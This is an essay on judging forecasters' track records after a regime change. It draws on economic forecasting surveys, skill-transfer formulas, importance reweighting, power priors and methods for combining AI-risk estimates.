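These figures are for averages, which can hide individuals who saw the crisis coming. Roubini did, but he was then much too gloomy about 2009. His record fits Denrell and Fang's findings, though it is only one case. To know how well people who predicted the 2008 crisis usually forecast afterwards, we would have to follow everyone who predicted a crisis, including those who had been predicting one every year.

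### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

The European Central Bank (ECB) has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999, and about 58 reply each time. *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, by Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, compares the average forecast of euro area inflation with actual inflation. In the table, a positive error means inflation was higher than forecast, and the typical error ignores direction.

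| Surveys held in | Average error, one year ahead | Typical error, one year ahead | Average error, two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | +0.33 points | 0.69 | +0.24 points |
| 2009–2019 | −0.16 points | 0.69 | −0.35 points |
| 2020–2023 | +3.04 points | 3.44 | +5.19 points |

For two decades the errors were modest and nearly cancelled out. Then inflation surged, and every two-year forecast in the last group was too low. They averaged 1.45% and hardly varied from one survey to the next, while inflation averaged 6.65%. The forecasters expected inflation to stay near its old average, but for two years it was far higher. This is a large example of the failure Clements and Hendry describe.

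Forecasters may have understood inflation better than these errors suggest. To forecast inflation, they have to make assumptions about oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and wages, and mistakes in those assumptions account for about 80% of the error in the one-year forecasts. A war that raises energy prices can ruin a forecast based on sound economics, and a better theory of inflation would not have helped forecasters predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The source of the error makes no difference to anyone relying on the forecast, but it matters for deciding what to correct.

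Forecasters had underestimated inflation before prices surged. They then raised their estimates, and their one-year-ahead forecasts in the surveys of late 2022 and early 2023 were too high. So the forecasters who expected the most inflation probably did best in 2021 and badly by the start of 2023.

A simple calculation shows how little a correct call on the surge may prove. Imagine someone with no insight at all who always takes the average one-year forecast and adds 0.3 points. The earlier formula for comparing a forecaster with a simple rule gives this person's improvement over the average forecast:

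2 × 0.3 × (average error) − 0.3².

That gives a gain of 0.11 per forecast in the first decade and a loss of 0.19 in the second. By the end of 2019 the person would have been slightly behind overall. In the surge, the gain rises to 1.73 per forecast, enough to put them clearly ahead over the whole 25 years. Nearly all of the lead in this impressive-looking record would come from one episode.

The surge also changed how economists forecast. The ECB asked its panel about their methods in 2023 and got 37 replies. About 60% said their models allowed for non-linear effects, such as prices responding more sharply to a large shock than to several small ones, up from around 30% in earlier surveys. Many also said the relationship between inflation and the rest of the economy had changed. This makes track records harder to use, because a forecaster who replaces a failed model may deserve more trust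 than before, but their old scores come from the old model.

### Do the rankings last?

Economists have asked whether statistical predictors, as well as people, stay accurate when the economy changes. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, tested up to 73 predictors per country on data from 1959 to 1999. Individual predictors were unstable over time and between countries, and on average they did worse than a simple rule that extrapolates from past growth. In earlier work on up to 38 indicators, mostly asset prices, Stock and Watson reached the stronger conclusion that an indicator's success in one period seemed unrelated to its usefulness in a later one.

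The rankings of models can change in the same way. Marco Aiolfi and Allan Timmermann developed a method of grouping models by their accuracy in one period and measuring how each group performs in the next. When other researchers applied it to models of stock returns, many of the worst models in one period became the best in the next. An investor would have done best, on average, by relying on models from the middle of the ranking.

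People could be more consistent than models because they can change their methods. D’Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010) studied 309 members of the American survey between 1968 and 2009 in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*. They divided each person's squared error by the average squared error for that quarter, so that nobody was penalized for forecasting in a difficult quarter, and then averaged each person's results. A score of 1 is average, and lower is better.

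To find out how good a score luck could produce, they randomly shuffled the actual forecasts among imaginary forecasters within each quarter, 1,000 times. An imaginary forecaster might get one person's forecast in spring and another's in summer. If the real scores were spread no more widely than the shuffled ones, there would be no sign of lasting differences in skill.

For growth in the current quarter, the forecaster who beat 95% of the others scored 0.249. Most shuffles gave between 0.156 and 0.326 for the same position, so luck alone could explain the result, partly because some people had made only a few forecasts. Among those with at least ten, the real scores did differ from the shuffled ones, mainly because a small group did very badly. The worst forecaster of current growth scored 6.7, while the worst score in most shuffles was between 2.0 and 3.4. After removing the worst fifth,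 D'Agostino and colleagues found little sign that the best of the remaining forecasters were truly better than the rest.

Researchers who later refined the test did find persistent differences in skill among economists. The original test had excluded some of the real differences by removing the worst fifth, and the average member of the survey had made only 20 forecasts, too few to separate people of similar ability. Even so, among those who remained, the person who beat 95% of the others at forecasting inflation a year ahead scored 0.595, better than the 0.628 to 0.724 that most of the shuffles gave. The safest lesson is that a record is more useful for ruling out bad forecasters than for choosing among good ones.

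The results were much the same before and after 1985, when the American economy became calmer. But testing each period separately doesn't show whether the same people forecast well in both, which is what we most want to know about a change of regime.

Rich and Tracy (2021) provide more direct evidence in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a study of the ECB's survey. They found systematic differences in accuracy, with some forecasters relatively more accurate in calm conditions and others in volatile ones. Those who forecast one variable well, such as growth, also tended to forecast others well, such as unemployment. This makes chance a less likely explanation for the differences, though the same shocks affect growth and unemployment together, so the two are not fully separate tests.

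This could explain why overall scores look so similar. Suppose Ann's squared errors are 20% below average in calm years and 20% above average in volatile ones, and Bob's are the reverse. If half the years are calm, both get an overall score of 1 and a test finds no difference between them. If nine of the last ten years were calm, Ann's score is 0.84 and Bob's is 1.16. Anyone choosing by record would pick Ann, but Bob would be the better choice if the next year were volatile.

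Forecasting institutions can also lose their lead. Candelon and Roccazzella (2024), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts in the Euro Area*, compared the ECB staff's forecasts with four other institutional or survey forecasts and four simple statistical models. They calculated, with hindsight, the weights that would have made a combination of these forecasts most accurate. The ECB's forecasts had the largest weight for 2009 to 2021, but when the researchers added 2022, that weight was no longer distinguishable from zero.

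The ECB still had the smallest average error over the whole period from 2009 to 2022, at 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 for the European Commission. A forecaster can remain accurate and still lose its weight, because the weight measures how much its forecast adds to the others. Squared errors also give a single extreme year a lot of influence. The ECB's lead in ordinary years was probably real, but it didn't help much in predicting which forecaster would add the most in 2022.

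### Why a plain average is hard to beat

In practice, giving all forecasters equal weight often works at least as well as giving more weight to the better ones. This surprising result is known as the forecast combination puzzle.

Part of the explanation is that even the best weights may improve only slightly on equal ones. Take two forecasters whose errors are independent and have variances of 1 and 1.5, a clear difference in skill. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625. Someone who knew exactly how good each forecaster was could reduce the error variance by only 4% compared with a plain average.

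Nobody knows the best weights exactly, so they have to be estimated from past outcomes. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, then after 20 outcomes the estimated weight on the better of two forecasters will typically be wrong by about 11 percentage points. That is enough to make the weighted forecast slightly less accurate than a simple average. Weighting takes about 23 outcomes to match the simple average with two forecasters, and longer with many forecasters because there are more weights to estimate.

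A change of regime makes weighting forecasters by past skill riskier still. If the forecaster with 60% of the weight now has the larger errors, the variance of the combined forecast rises to 0.70. Compared with equal weights, the skill-based weights lower the variance by 0.025 if the ranking survives and raise it by 0.075 if the ranking reverses. They are therefore worth using only if the ranking has more than a 75% chance of surviving, even if we measured past skill perfectly.

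Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested whether other ways of combining forecasts from the ECB's survey beat the plain average. They tried dropping extreme forecasts, weighting people by past accuracy, estimating the best weights statistically, and pulling those estimates towards a standard value. Few of these methods beat the plain average for growth and unemployment, but more did for inflation.

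Genre and colleagues also tried many methods, and some may look good by chance. If each of 20 useless methods had an independent 5% chance of appearing to work, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. After adjusting for this problem, they warned against assuming that any of the improvements would last.

Inflation forecasts give a particular reason to take that warning seriously. In an early version of the analysis, covering 2004 to 2008, the weighted forecasts did better partly because the plain average kept underestimating inflation. Weights based on past accuracy would have favoured forecasters who tended to predict higher inflation. In the following decade, the average forecast was too high, so the same weights would probably have made it worse.

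The early version also tested putting all the weight on the forecaster who had been most accurate recently. This made one-year growth forecasts noticeably worse between 2004 and 2008. During the collapse of 2009 it did slightly better than the plain average, probably because the recent leader adapted faster than many other forecasters. Every method missed the start and depth of the recession. Recent accuracy may be more useful just after a break than at other times, although this is a single episode.

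Stock and Watson reached a similar conclusion to Genre and colleagues with a different kind of forecast. Their most successful combinations, such as the mean, gave the least weight to recent performance. However, weights based on performance have beaten a plain average in tests on statistical models of inflation in the euro area. Averaging can help after a break because different models go wrong in different ways and some of their errors cancel, but it can't help when everyone makes the same mistake, as forecasters did in 2008.

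### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI forecasts can fail in much the same way. In AI, an average growth rate shifted. A forecaster who keeps using the old rate will be wrong in the same direction every year, like the model in the growth example, and will fall further behind each time. The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts in spring 2026 seem to have made this error.

The remedy applies less well to AI forecasting. An intercept correction works if the average moves once and then stays put, but AI's contribution to AI research may keep moving it. The correction would then always be one step behind, though still much better than no correction.

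Economic breaks also tend to reverse, at least partly. Economies are in recession only about 12% of the time, and central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation back down. Economists who expected inflation to return to about 2% were badly wrong in 2022, but by early 2024 the panel's long-term forecasts were still at 2.0% and inflation had fallen most of the way back. Forecasters who did well in normal times can be useful again when those times return. AI has no known normal rate of progress to return to, and no institution whose job is to restore one, so someone who predicted AI well before 2024 may never work under those conditions again.

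There is much less evidence for AI. Economists can study 153 recessions, or decades of quarterly survey forecasts of the same quantities. Rich and Tracy could tell who was good in volatile conditions because the same people had forecast through several volatile periods. AI has had perhaps two breaks since 2020, and its questions keep changing because researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones once models reach the top. We can't yet identify AI forecasters who do well in volatile conditions, even if they exist.

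AI track records could be more useful than economists' records in one respect. Professional economists have similar training and data and read one another's forecasts, which helps explain why their scores are close together. In late 2007, the standard deviation of their one-year growth forecasts for the euro area was less than 0.2 percentage points. AI forecasters disagree far more and have more varied backgrounds, so differences in skill among them may be larger and easier to detect.

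Because forecasts of AI risk differ so widely, choosing how to average them also matters about as much as choosing whom to trust. If one economist predicts 1% growth and another 2%, nearly any way of averaging gives about 1.5%. If one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 1.6%. Both methods weight the two people equally, but the ordinary average is much closer to the more worried person's estimate than the log-odds average is.

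## How much should an old record count in a new regime?

An old record counts for less in a new regime because some of the old score was luck, which won't repeat, and some of the real skill may not carry over. A short formula accounts for both losses, and anyone can recalculate it with different numbers. The transfer correlation is the hard number to choose, because nobody has measured it for forecasts of AI.

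### The transfer formula

The transfer correlation, ρ, is the correlation between people's true skill in the old regime and their true skill in the new one, across a large hypothetical group who forecast in both. In each regime, a person's skill is the number of standard deviations they are above or below the group's average, so skill has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

We can't see true skill. We see an old score, x, which is old skill plus luck. If x is an average over n independent questions, luck adds a variance of k/n, where k is again the number of questions at which skill and luck matter equally. This gives the same reliability as before, R = n/(n + k), and the best estimate of the person's old skill is Rx. Someone who was one standard deviation better than average in the old regime will on average be ρ standard deviations better in the new one, so

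expected new skill = ρRx.

Suppose someone scored x = 2 over 100 questions, and k is 50. Then R is 2/3, and the estimate of their old skill is 1.33. The table shows how much of that estimate remains in the new regime.

| ρ | Expected new skill | Chance of being above average | New questions that 100 old ones are worth | New questions that an unlimited old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 99% | 100 | no limit |
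| 0.8 | 1.07 | 92% | 37 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 77% | 10 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 61% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The last two columns come from comparing how much uncertainty each kind of record removes. Before we know anything about a person, the variance of their new skill is 1. The old record reduces it to 1 − ρ²R. A record of m questions from the new regime loses nothing in transfer, so it would reduce the variance to 1 − m/(m + k), which equals k/(m + k). Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

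m = kρ²R / (1 − ρ²R).

At ρ = 0.5, ten questions from the new regime therefore reveal as much about someone's new skill as 100 from the old one. A longer old record helps surprisingly little. As n grows, R approaches 1 and m approaches kρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is about 17, so even an unlimited number of further old questions would be worth only about seven more new ones. They would measure the person's old skill more precisely, but most of the remaining uncertainty is about how their skill differs in the new regime.

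These figures assume that old and new skill are linearly related and that luck in one regime is unrelated to luck in the other. The percentages in the third column also assume normal distributions. The questions must be independent, so n should be the effective sample size. If 20 AI questions all depended on one surge and carry as much information as three independent questions, then at ρ = 0.5 the whole record counts for less than one new question.

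The unit of x is a standard deviation of true skill, not of the scores in a league table, which include luck and are therefore more spread out. In this example, a person with x = 2 would stand about 1.6 standard deviations above the average in the table. Dividing the number of standard deviations above the table's average by √R gives x.

The value of k is also a choice. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition suggested 14 to 23, well below 50. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, gives some support for a higher figure. It found that past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of individual forecasts in the next season, and k = 50 implies about 0.11. (An estimate of AI risk is one individual forecast, so even in a stable world we would learn little from a record about whether that estimate is good.) With k = 20,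 the person in the example has an expected new skill of 0.83 at ρ = 0.5, instead of 0.67, because the old score contains less luck. But the record is worth only about five new questions instead of ten, because we learn more from each new question.

### What has been measured, and what is a guess

Most studies report correlations between scores. Luck weakens these, as it did in the XPT's comparison of accuracy with risk estimates, but here it affects both records:

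correlation between scores = ρ × √(R₁R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two records. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected many such correlations, which fill all but one row of the table below. "Discrimination" is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

| Records compared | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|
| Random halves of the same person's questions, Good Judgment Project | 0.74 |
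| One season and the next, accuracy adjusted for participation (*Measuring Judgment Quality*) | 0.70 |
| One season and the next, rank by Brier score, Good Judgment Project | 0.37 and 0.44 |
| One season and the next, rank by earnings in prediction markets | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Short-term and long-term questions, Tetlock's political experts | 0.53 (calibration), 0.44 (discrimination) |
| Inside and outside the expert's specialty, Tetlock's political experts | 0.39 (calibration), 0.31 (discrimination) |

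The first row compares halves of records from a single period, so 0.74 is roughly the reliability of half a record, about 21 questions. If we assume the same reliability for the other rows, we can correct them by dividing by 0.74. The ranks by Brier score then imply a ρ of 0.50 to 0.59 between consecutive seasons, while the participation-adjusted figure implies 0.95. That is a wide range for conditions that hardly changed. It arises partly because *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* multiplies accuracy by the share of questions a person answered. People who answer a lot of questions one year tend to do so the next, which raises the correlation even without any lasting insight into events.

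Tetlock's experts are more relevant to our question, because their task changed. The same correction gives about 0.6 to 0.7 for moving from short-term to long-term questions, and 0.4 to 0.5 for leaving one's specialty. The correction is rough because the 0.74 comes from volunteers in a different tournament.

These figures suggest that 0.5 is a sensible starting value when the subject changes. But someone who moves from election forecasts to AI risk changes both subject and horizon. If the two changes weaken the correlation independently, the correlations multiply to give 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The 100 old questions are then worth between four and five new ones, before any allowance for the change of regime.

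Two other studies point to a more general skill. The abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that a one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events. The tests in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, together with people's backgrounds, explained only 11 to 14%, but the newer test also includes some real forecasting questions and measures narrower abilities, such as sensitivity to base rates. The top 20% of those who took the newer test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. If one ability explains so much of people's accuracy, ρ between ordinary subjects should be high.

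In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave superforecasters laboratory problems unrelated to their tournament. In one, people put numbers on phrases such as "almost certain" as applied to different events. Good judges should give a phrase much the same meaning each time. In another, they played a commander who has intercepted a message and must choose which enemy data logs to steal to work out who sent it. Superforecasters matched or beat both ordinary forecasters and undergraduates throughout. But the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training, so the difference may partly reflect what superforecasters had learned in their teams. Doing well on a puzzle with a known answer also shows little about whether someone will notice that the world has changed.

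There is little evidence about AI forecasting itself. Epoch AI mentions that among the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. We would expect this if skill carries over, but two well-known people are a tiny, selected sample. The survey's medians don't help estimate ρ, because ρ concerns how forecasters perform relative to one another, and a whole group can misjudge revenue while its ranking stays the same.

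A low correlation among elite forecasters would also be hard to interpret. Suppose ρ is 0.5 in the whole population and we study only the top 2% by old skill. The spread of old skill within this group is about a third of the population's, which lowers the correlation to 0.19. The old record would then be nearly useless for ranking the group's members, even though it was useful for choosing them. Atanasov and Himmelstein similarly warn that IQ would seem to matter little in a tournament that admitted only people with an IQ above 140.

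The rest is reasoned guesswork. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a period of technological stagnation, much as start-ups adapted to low interest rates. Its example is a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. Forecasters who say roughly 0% will have a better record than those who say 2% until a catastrophe happens, and there is about a two in three chance that none happens in 20 years. If forecasters have adapted in this way, ρ could be low for the people with the best scores. The mechanism is plausible but unquantified.

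People do act on guesses of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to experts'. One of its three reasons was the superforecasters' record, based on a survey in which they and academics predicted the effects of development programmes two to nine years after the programmes began. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The essay acknowledges that this is scant evidence and that the task was very different from forecasting catastrophes over a century. The lack of a significant difference also gives no reason to prefer either group, whatever the value of ρ.

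### When good extrapolators do worst

The transfer correlation could even be negative. Rich and Tracy found that some economists do relatively well in calm conditions and others in volatile ones. That is compatible with a negative correlation, and there is now an example among AI systems.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked language models to forecast ranges of values for quantities in a computer game about building empires, such as a state's treasury or population. More capable models tended to be more accurate at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate at the longest (−0.42). The more capable models detected the growth trends and raised the top of their ranges to match. When a war or a conquest ended the growth, those high values were far from the outcome.

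To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. The correlation between a model's capability and its forecasting performance was −0.62. It was +0.61 when growth was linear before a similar fall. So a break reversed the ranking only when the growth before it was accelerating. Real data on Covid cases, American house prices and hyperinflation gave correlations between −0.54 and −0.67, but the researchers had picked those cases because the trend broke. Their measles data from 1928 to 1962 avoid that problem because they include every season with usable records. In those data, more capable models did better when forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse at 16 weeks (−0.42).

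Telling the models what they were forecasting helped only sometimes. Naming the country turned the correlation positive for Covid cases, but naming the hyperinflation made no difference. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast of Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

This should worry anyone relying on people who became known for extrapolating exponential trends in AI. They will probably keep doing well if the trends continue, but if a chip shortage or a treaty stops a trend, they could be among the worst forecasters of what follows. The evidence is indirect. It concerns language models, and it compares accuracy with general capability, whereas ρ would compare old accuracy with new accuracy. Breaks in AI trends have also been upward so far, unlike the break a shortage or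 treaty would cause.

The choice of score also matters. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, judged by Brier score, more capable models did better even at long horizons (+0.45). Suppose forecasters are asked whether an AI's time horizon will exceed 50 hours, and it turns out to be 40. One who expected 100 hours and another who expected a million may both have said 90%, in which case they get the same Brier score. Most scored forecasts of AI are on questions like this, so a forecaster's record could barely show a tendency to overshoot wildly.

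If ρ were negative, a good old record would still be informative, but it would be a reason to trust the forecaster less. At ρ = −0.4, the person who scored 2 over 100 questions has an expected new skill of −0.53, and their record is as informative as six new questions.

### Reweighting by type of question

If the new regime differs only in its mix of questions, we can correct for that without guessing ρ. In this case, some types of question become more common and others rarer, but a forecaster's expected score on each type stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, an idea that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

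Suppose Ann has a Brier score of 0.12 on 80 technical questions and 0.28 on 20 political ones. Her average is 0.152. If only 30% of the questions that now matter are technical, her expected score is

0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.232.

Bob scored 0.18 and 0.20 on the same questions. His average with the old mix, 0.184, is worse than Ann's, but his average with the new mix, 0.194, is better than hers, even though neither forecaster has changed.

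We can get the same result by weighting each old question by its type's new share divided by its old share. A technical question gets 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and a political one gets 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. Most of Ann's new score therefore rests on 20 questions, and it is much noisier than an average of 100. *P3O* (2019), a paper on training AI agents, uses a measure from Kong (1992) for this loss: the number of observations drawn directly from the new mix that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula for it is

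effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here that is 100²/256.25, or 39. If the penalties on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of Ann's score rises from 0.025 to 0.040. That is about the size of Bob's new lead, so the lead could easily be luck even if the new mix is exactly right.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* describes one remedy, which is to make the weights more even by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, Ann's score becomes 0.189 and the effective sample size rises to 75. That estimate is steadier but too favourable to her, since it still gives the technical questions too much weight.

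Forecasting accuracy varies a good deal by subject, at least for AI systems. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports that the models' average score on its accuracy index, where higher is better, ranged from 49.1 on culture to 63.2 on health. It recommends always reporting accuracy alongside the subjects covered. Some of that range probably reflects how hard the questions were. If everyone scores 0.28 on politics, giving politics more weight will make everyone's record look worse without changing who is best. For choosing between people, it's therefore better to reweight scores already adjusted for difficulty.

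Reweighting fails when a new type of question has no old counterpart. Suppose 30% of the new questions are technical, 50% are ordinary politics and 20% are about how the public reacts to AI accidents. The weight for the last group would be 0.2 divided by zero. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) states the general condition that the new cases must lie within the range of the old ones. We can say only that the first two groups contribute 0.176 to Ann's expected score and the third adds anything from 0 to 0.2. Leaving out the third group and reweighting the rest would give a single number, but it would assume that she forecasts reactions to AI accidents as well as she forecasts the other questions.

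Dividing questions more finely creates the same problem. If we sort Ann's 100 questions by two subjects, three horizons and four countries, the 24 groups hold about four questions each on average, and some will probably be empty. The 2020 paper therefore recommends using fewer features, and shows that this can raise the effective sample size. But broad groups hide differences. A "politics" group might include both a parliamentary vote and a chip treaty between the United States and China.

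Even within a familiar category, the forecasting task can change. Forecasting AI legislation in 2023, when few voters cared about it, may have been a different task from forecasting it now. Reweighting can't detect this change, so a value of ρ below 1 for political questions has to allow for it. The two corrections can be used together only if ρ compares performance on the same subject in both regimes. Tetlock's correlations between experts' performance inside and outside their specialties already include the effect of a new subject. Reweighting by subject and then applying such a ρ would count the change of subject against the forecaster twice.

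### Counting an old question as a fraction of a new one

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to use data from an earlier trial. The data are relevant, but hospitals, treatments and the disease may have changed since. One method, the "power prior," counts each old observation as a fraction of a new one. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* uses it to inform the analysis of a cancer trial with results from an earlier one.

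The method starts from the likelihood, which is how probable the observed results would be if the unknown quantity had a given value. It raises the old data's likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

updated belief ∝ (likelihood of new data) × (likelihood of old data)ᵃ × initial belief.

The likelihood of independent observations is a product with one factor for each, so raising it to the power 0.1 is the same as counting each observation as a tenth of an observation. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the method as adding a × n₀ patients to the new study, where a is the power and n₀ is the number of patients in the old study. At a = 0 the old data have no influence, and at a = 1 they count in full.

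Suppose a forecaster gave each of a set of events an 80% chance. In the old regime, 80 out of 100 such events happened, and in the new one, five out of ten have. Leaving aside any initial belief, we should estimate the chance of the next such event as (80a + 5)/(100a + 10), where a is the weight of an old event relative to a new one.

| Weight on each old question (a) | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
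| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 77% |

The main criticism of the power prior in clinical research is that it's hard to choose a. *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* describes two approaches. The first is to fix a and check how the answer changes with other values, and the second is to treat a as unknown and estimate it along with everything else. The second approach needs new data to show how well the old data fit. There are few such data for most forecasts of AI and none for catastrophe, so the first approach is the one left. In the example, trying several values shows that the answer depends heavily on whether a is nearer 0 or 0.5, and hardly at all on whether it is 0.5 or 1.

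The value of a that matches a given ρ depends on the length of the old record. At ρ = 0.5, 100 old questions were worth ten new ones, so a would be 0.1. With 1,000 old questions, a = 0.1 would count them as 100 new ones, but at the same ρ the transfer formula makes them worth about 16, and no old record worth more than 17. *The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* discounts old data because the samples may differ and because a very large old data set can overwhelm a small new one. A single fixed fraction does not solve the second problem.

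The methods also give different results for the person who scored 2 over 100 questions. The power prior with a = 0.1 leaves the same uncertainty as the transfer formula but gives an expected new skill of 0.33, half the formula's 0.67. Raising a to 0.25 brings the estimate up to 0.67 but leaves too little uncertainty. No value of a matches both the formula's estimate and its uncertainty, because the power prior treats skill as the same in both regimes and the old data as less informative about it. The transfer formula describes the problem better when a person's underlying ability may have shifted. The power prior is more convenient when there are new results to add, or when the goal is to estimate something like the frequency above rather than to rank people.

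### Combining a 1% estimate with a 20% estimate

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. After studying their records, we give the lower estimate 60% of the weight. Someone who thinks the old records count for less, or that the second forecaster adapted better, gives the lower estimate 40%. How much that disagreement matters depends on how we combine the estimates.

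We can again average either the probabilities or the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p).

| Weight on the 1% estimate | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8.6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 40% | 12.4% | 6.5% |

Lowering the weight from 60% to 40% raises the risk estimate by 3.8 percentage points under one method and 3.0 under the other. Switching methods at a fixed weight changes the estimate by 5 to 6 points. Two people who agree completely about both track records could therefore reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of two.

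The right method depends on why we think the forecasters disagree. If one has the right model of the world and the other is mistaken, and the weights are our probabilities for which is which, then averaging the probabilities is correct. A 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20% give an overall risk of 8.6%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this method, using two experts who say 1% and 10%. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both forecasters are estimating the same risk from noisy evidence, and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by it. Another advantage is that if a report leads both forecasters to double their odds, the combined odds double too, without any change to the weights.

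The disagreement over AI seems closer to the first description. In the 2023 project on the roots of disagreement, sceptics and worried participants understood each other's arguments but started from different views of how the world changes. That favours averaging their probabilities, though the right figure could lie between 1% and 20% or outside that range.

With equal weights, lowering the 1% estimate to 0.01% would cut the average of log-odds from 4.8% to 0.5% but hardly change the average of probabilities. Anyone who averages log-odds is therefore relying on forecasters to tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-ten-thousand risk, and few track records contain enough rare events to test whether they can. The average of probabilities is more sensitive to high estimates, so one person who carelessly says 50% can dominate it.

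To see how much ρ affects the combined estimate, suppose the forecaster who says 1% scored 2 over 100 questions and the forecaster who says 20% is average. Suppose also that each standard deviation of expected skill multiplies a forecaster's relative weight by 1.5, which is only a guess. The 1% estimate then gets 63% of the weight at ρ = 1 and 53% at ρ = 0.2. Averaging probabilities with these weights gives 8.0% at ρ = 1 and 10.0% at ρ = 0.2, while averaging log-odds gives 3.2% and 4.4%.

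## How fast should trust shift once new results arrive?

After a change of regime, the first new results are the most relevant evidence about whom to trust, but they are few, and the more plentiful old results may mislead. A panel that reacts strongly to every surprise will mostly be responding to luck, but if it waits for certainty, it may follow the wrong forecasters for years.

### How much of the old record to keep

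*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break is often better than discarding all of it. Old data bias an estimate towards conditions that no longer hold, but they also make it less variable, which can more than make up for the bias.

Suppose we want to estimate a forecaster's expected Brier score in the new regime from 100 old questions and ten new ones. Luck gives the penalty on each question a standard deviation of s = 0.25, and the expected score changed by d at the break. If we average v₁ old questions with v₂ new ones, our estimate has a mean squared error of

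d² × [v₁/(v₁ + v₂)]² + s²/(v₁ + v₂).

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as we add old questions, while the second comes from luck and shrinks as we add them. The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of their sum.

| Change in expected score (d) | Error using only the 10 new questions | Error using all 110 | Best number of old questions to keep | Error with that number |
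|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.079 | 0.030 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 100 | 0.051 |
| 0.10 | 0.079 | 0.094 | 5 | 0.073 |
| 0.20 | 0.079 | 0.183 | 1 | 0.078 |

The best number of old questions to use falls from 100 to five as the change grows from about 0.06 to 0.10. But we can't tell from ten new questions whether the change was 0.05 or 0.10, because their average is typically off by 0.08.

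Pesaran and Timmermann ran into the same difficulty in simulations with 100 to 200 observations. A method that calculated the best amount of old data to include generally did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break, because it relied on poor estimates of the break's date and size. Even when a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the standard method placed it at 62 on average. Discarding the old data worked well after large breaks. After small ones, averaging forecasts made from many different windows of data worked better, and this reduced accuracy by only 2 or 3% when there was no break. *Forecast combination across estimation windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2011) found that such averaging beats a single window for all but the smallest breaks. A panel could do something similar by calculating weights from the past six months, the past two years and the whole record,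 then averaging the three sets.

If conditions change gradually, the record has no single cutoff date. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reviews methods that keep all the data but give each result less weight as it ages. If a panel scores 40 questions a year and halves each result's weight every year, even an endless record has an effective sample size of only 120.

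### Testing whether relative accuracy has changed

A break in AI progress doesn't necessarily change which forecasters are best. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts made almost the same forecast of METR's time horizon, so their shared error gave no reason to prefer either group. Rossi notes more generally that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. We should therefore look for changes in the forecasters' scores rather than in AI progress.

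An average over the whole record can hide such changes. Rossi compares two forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate since 1973, one from a model based on interest rates and one from a rule that predicts no change. Their mean squared errors are almost the same (0.0249 and 0.0245), and standard tests find no significant difference. But the interest-rate model was better in the mid-1980s and then lost its lead.

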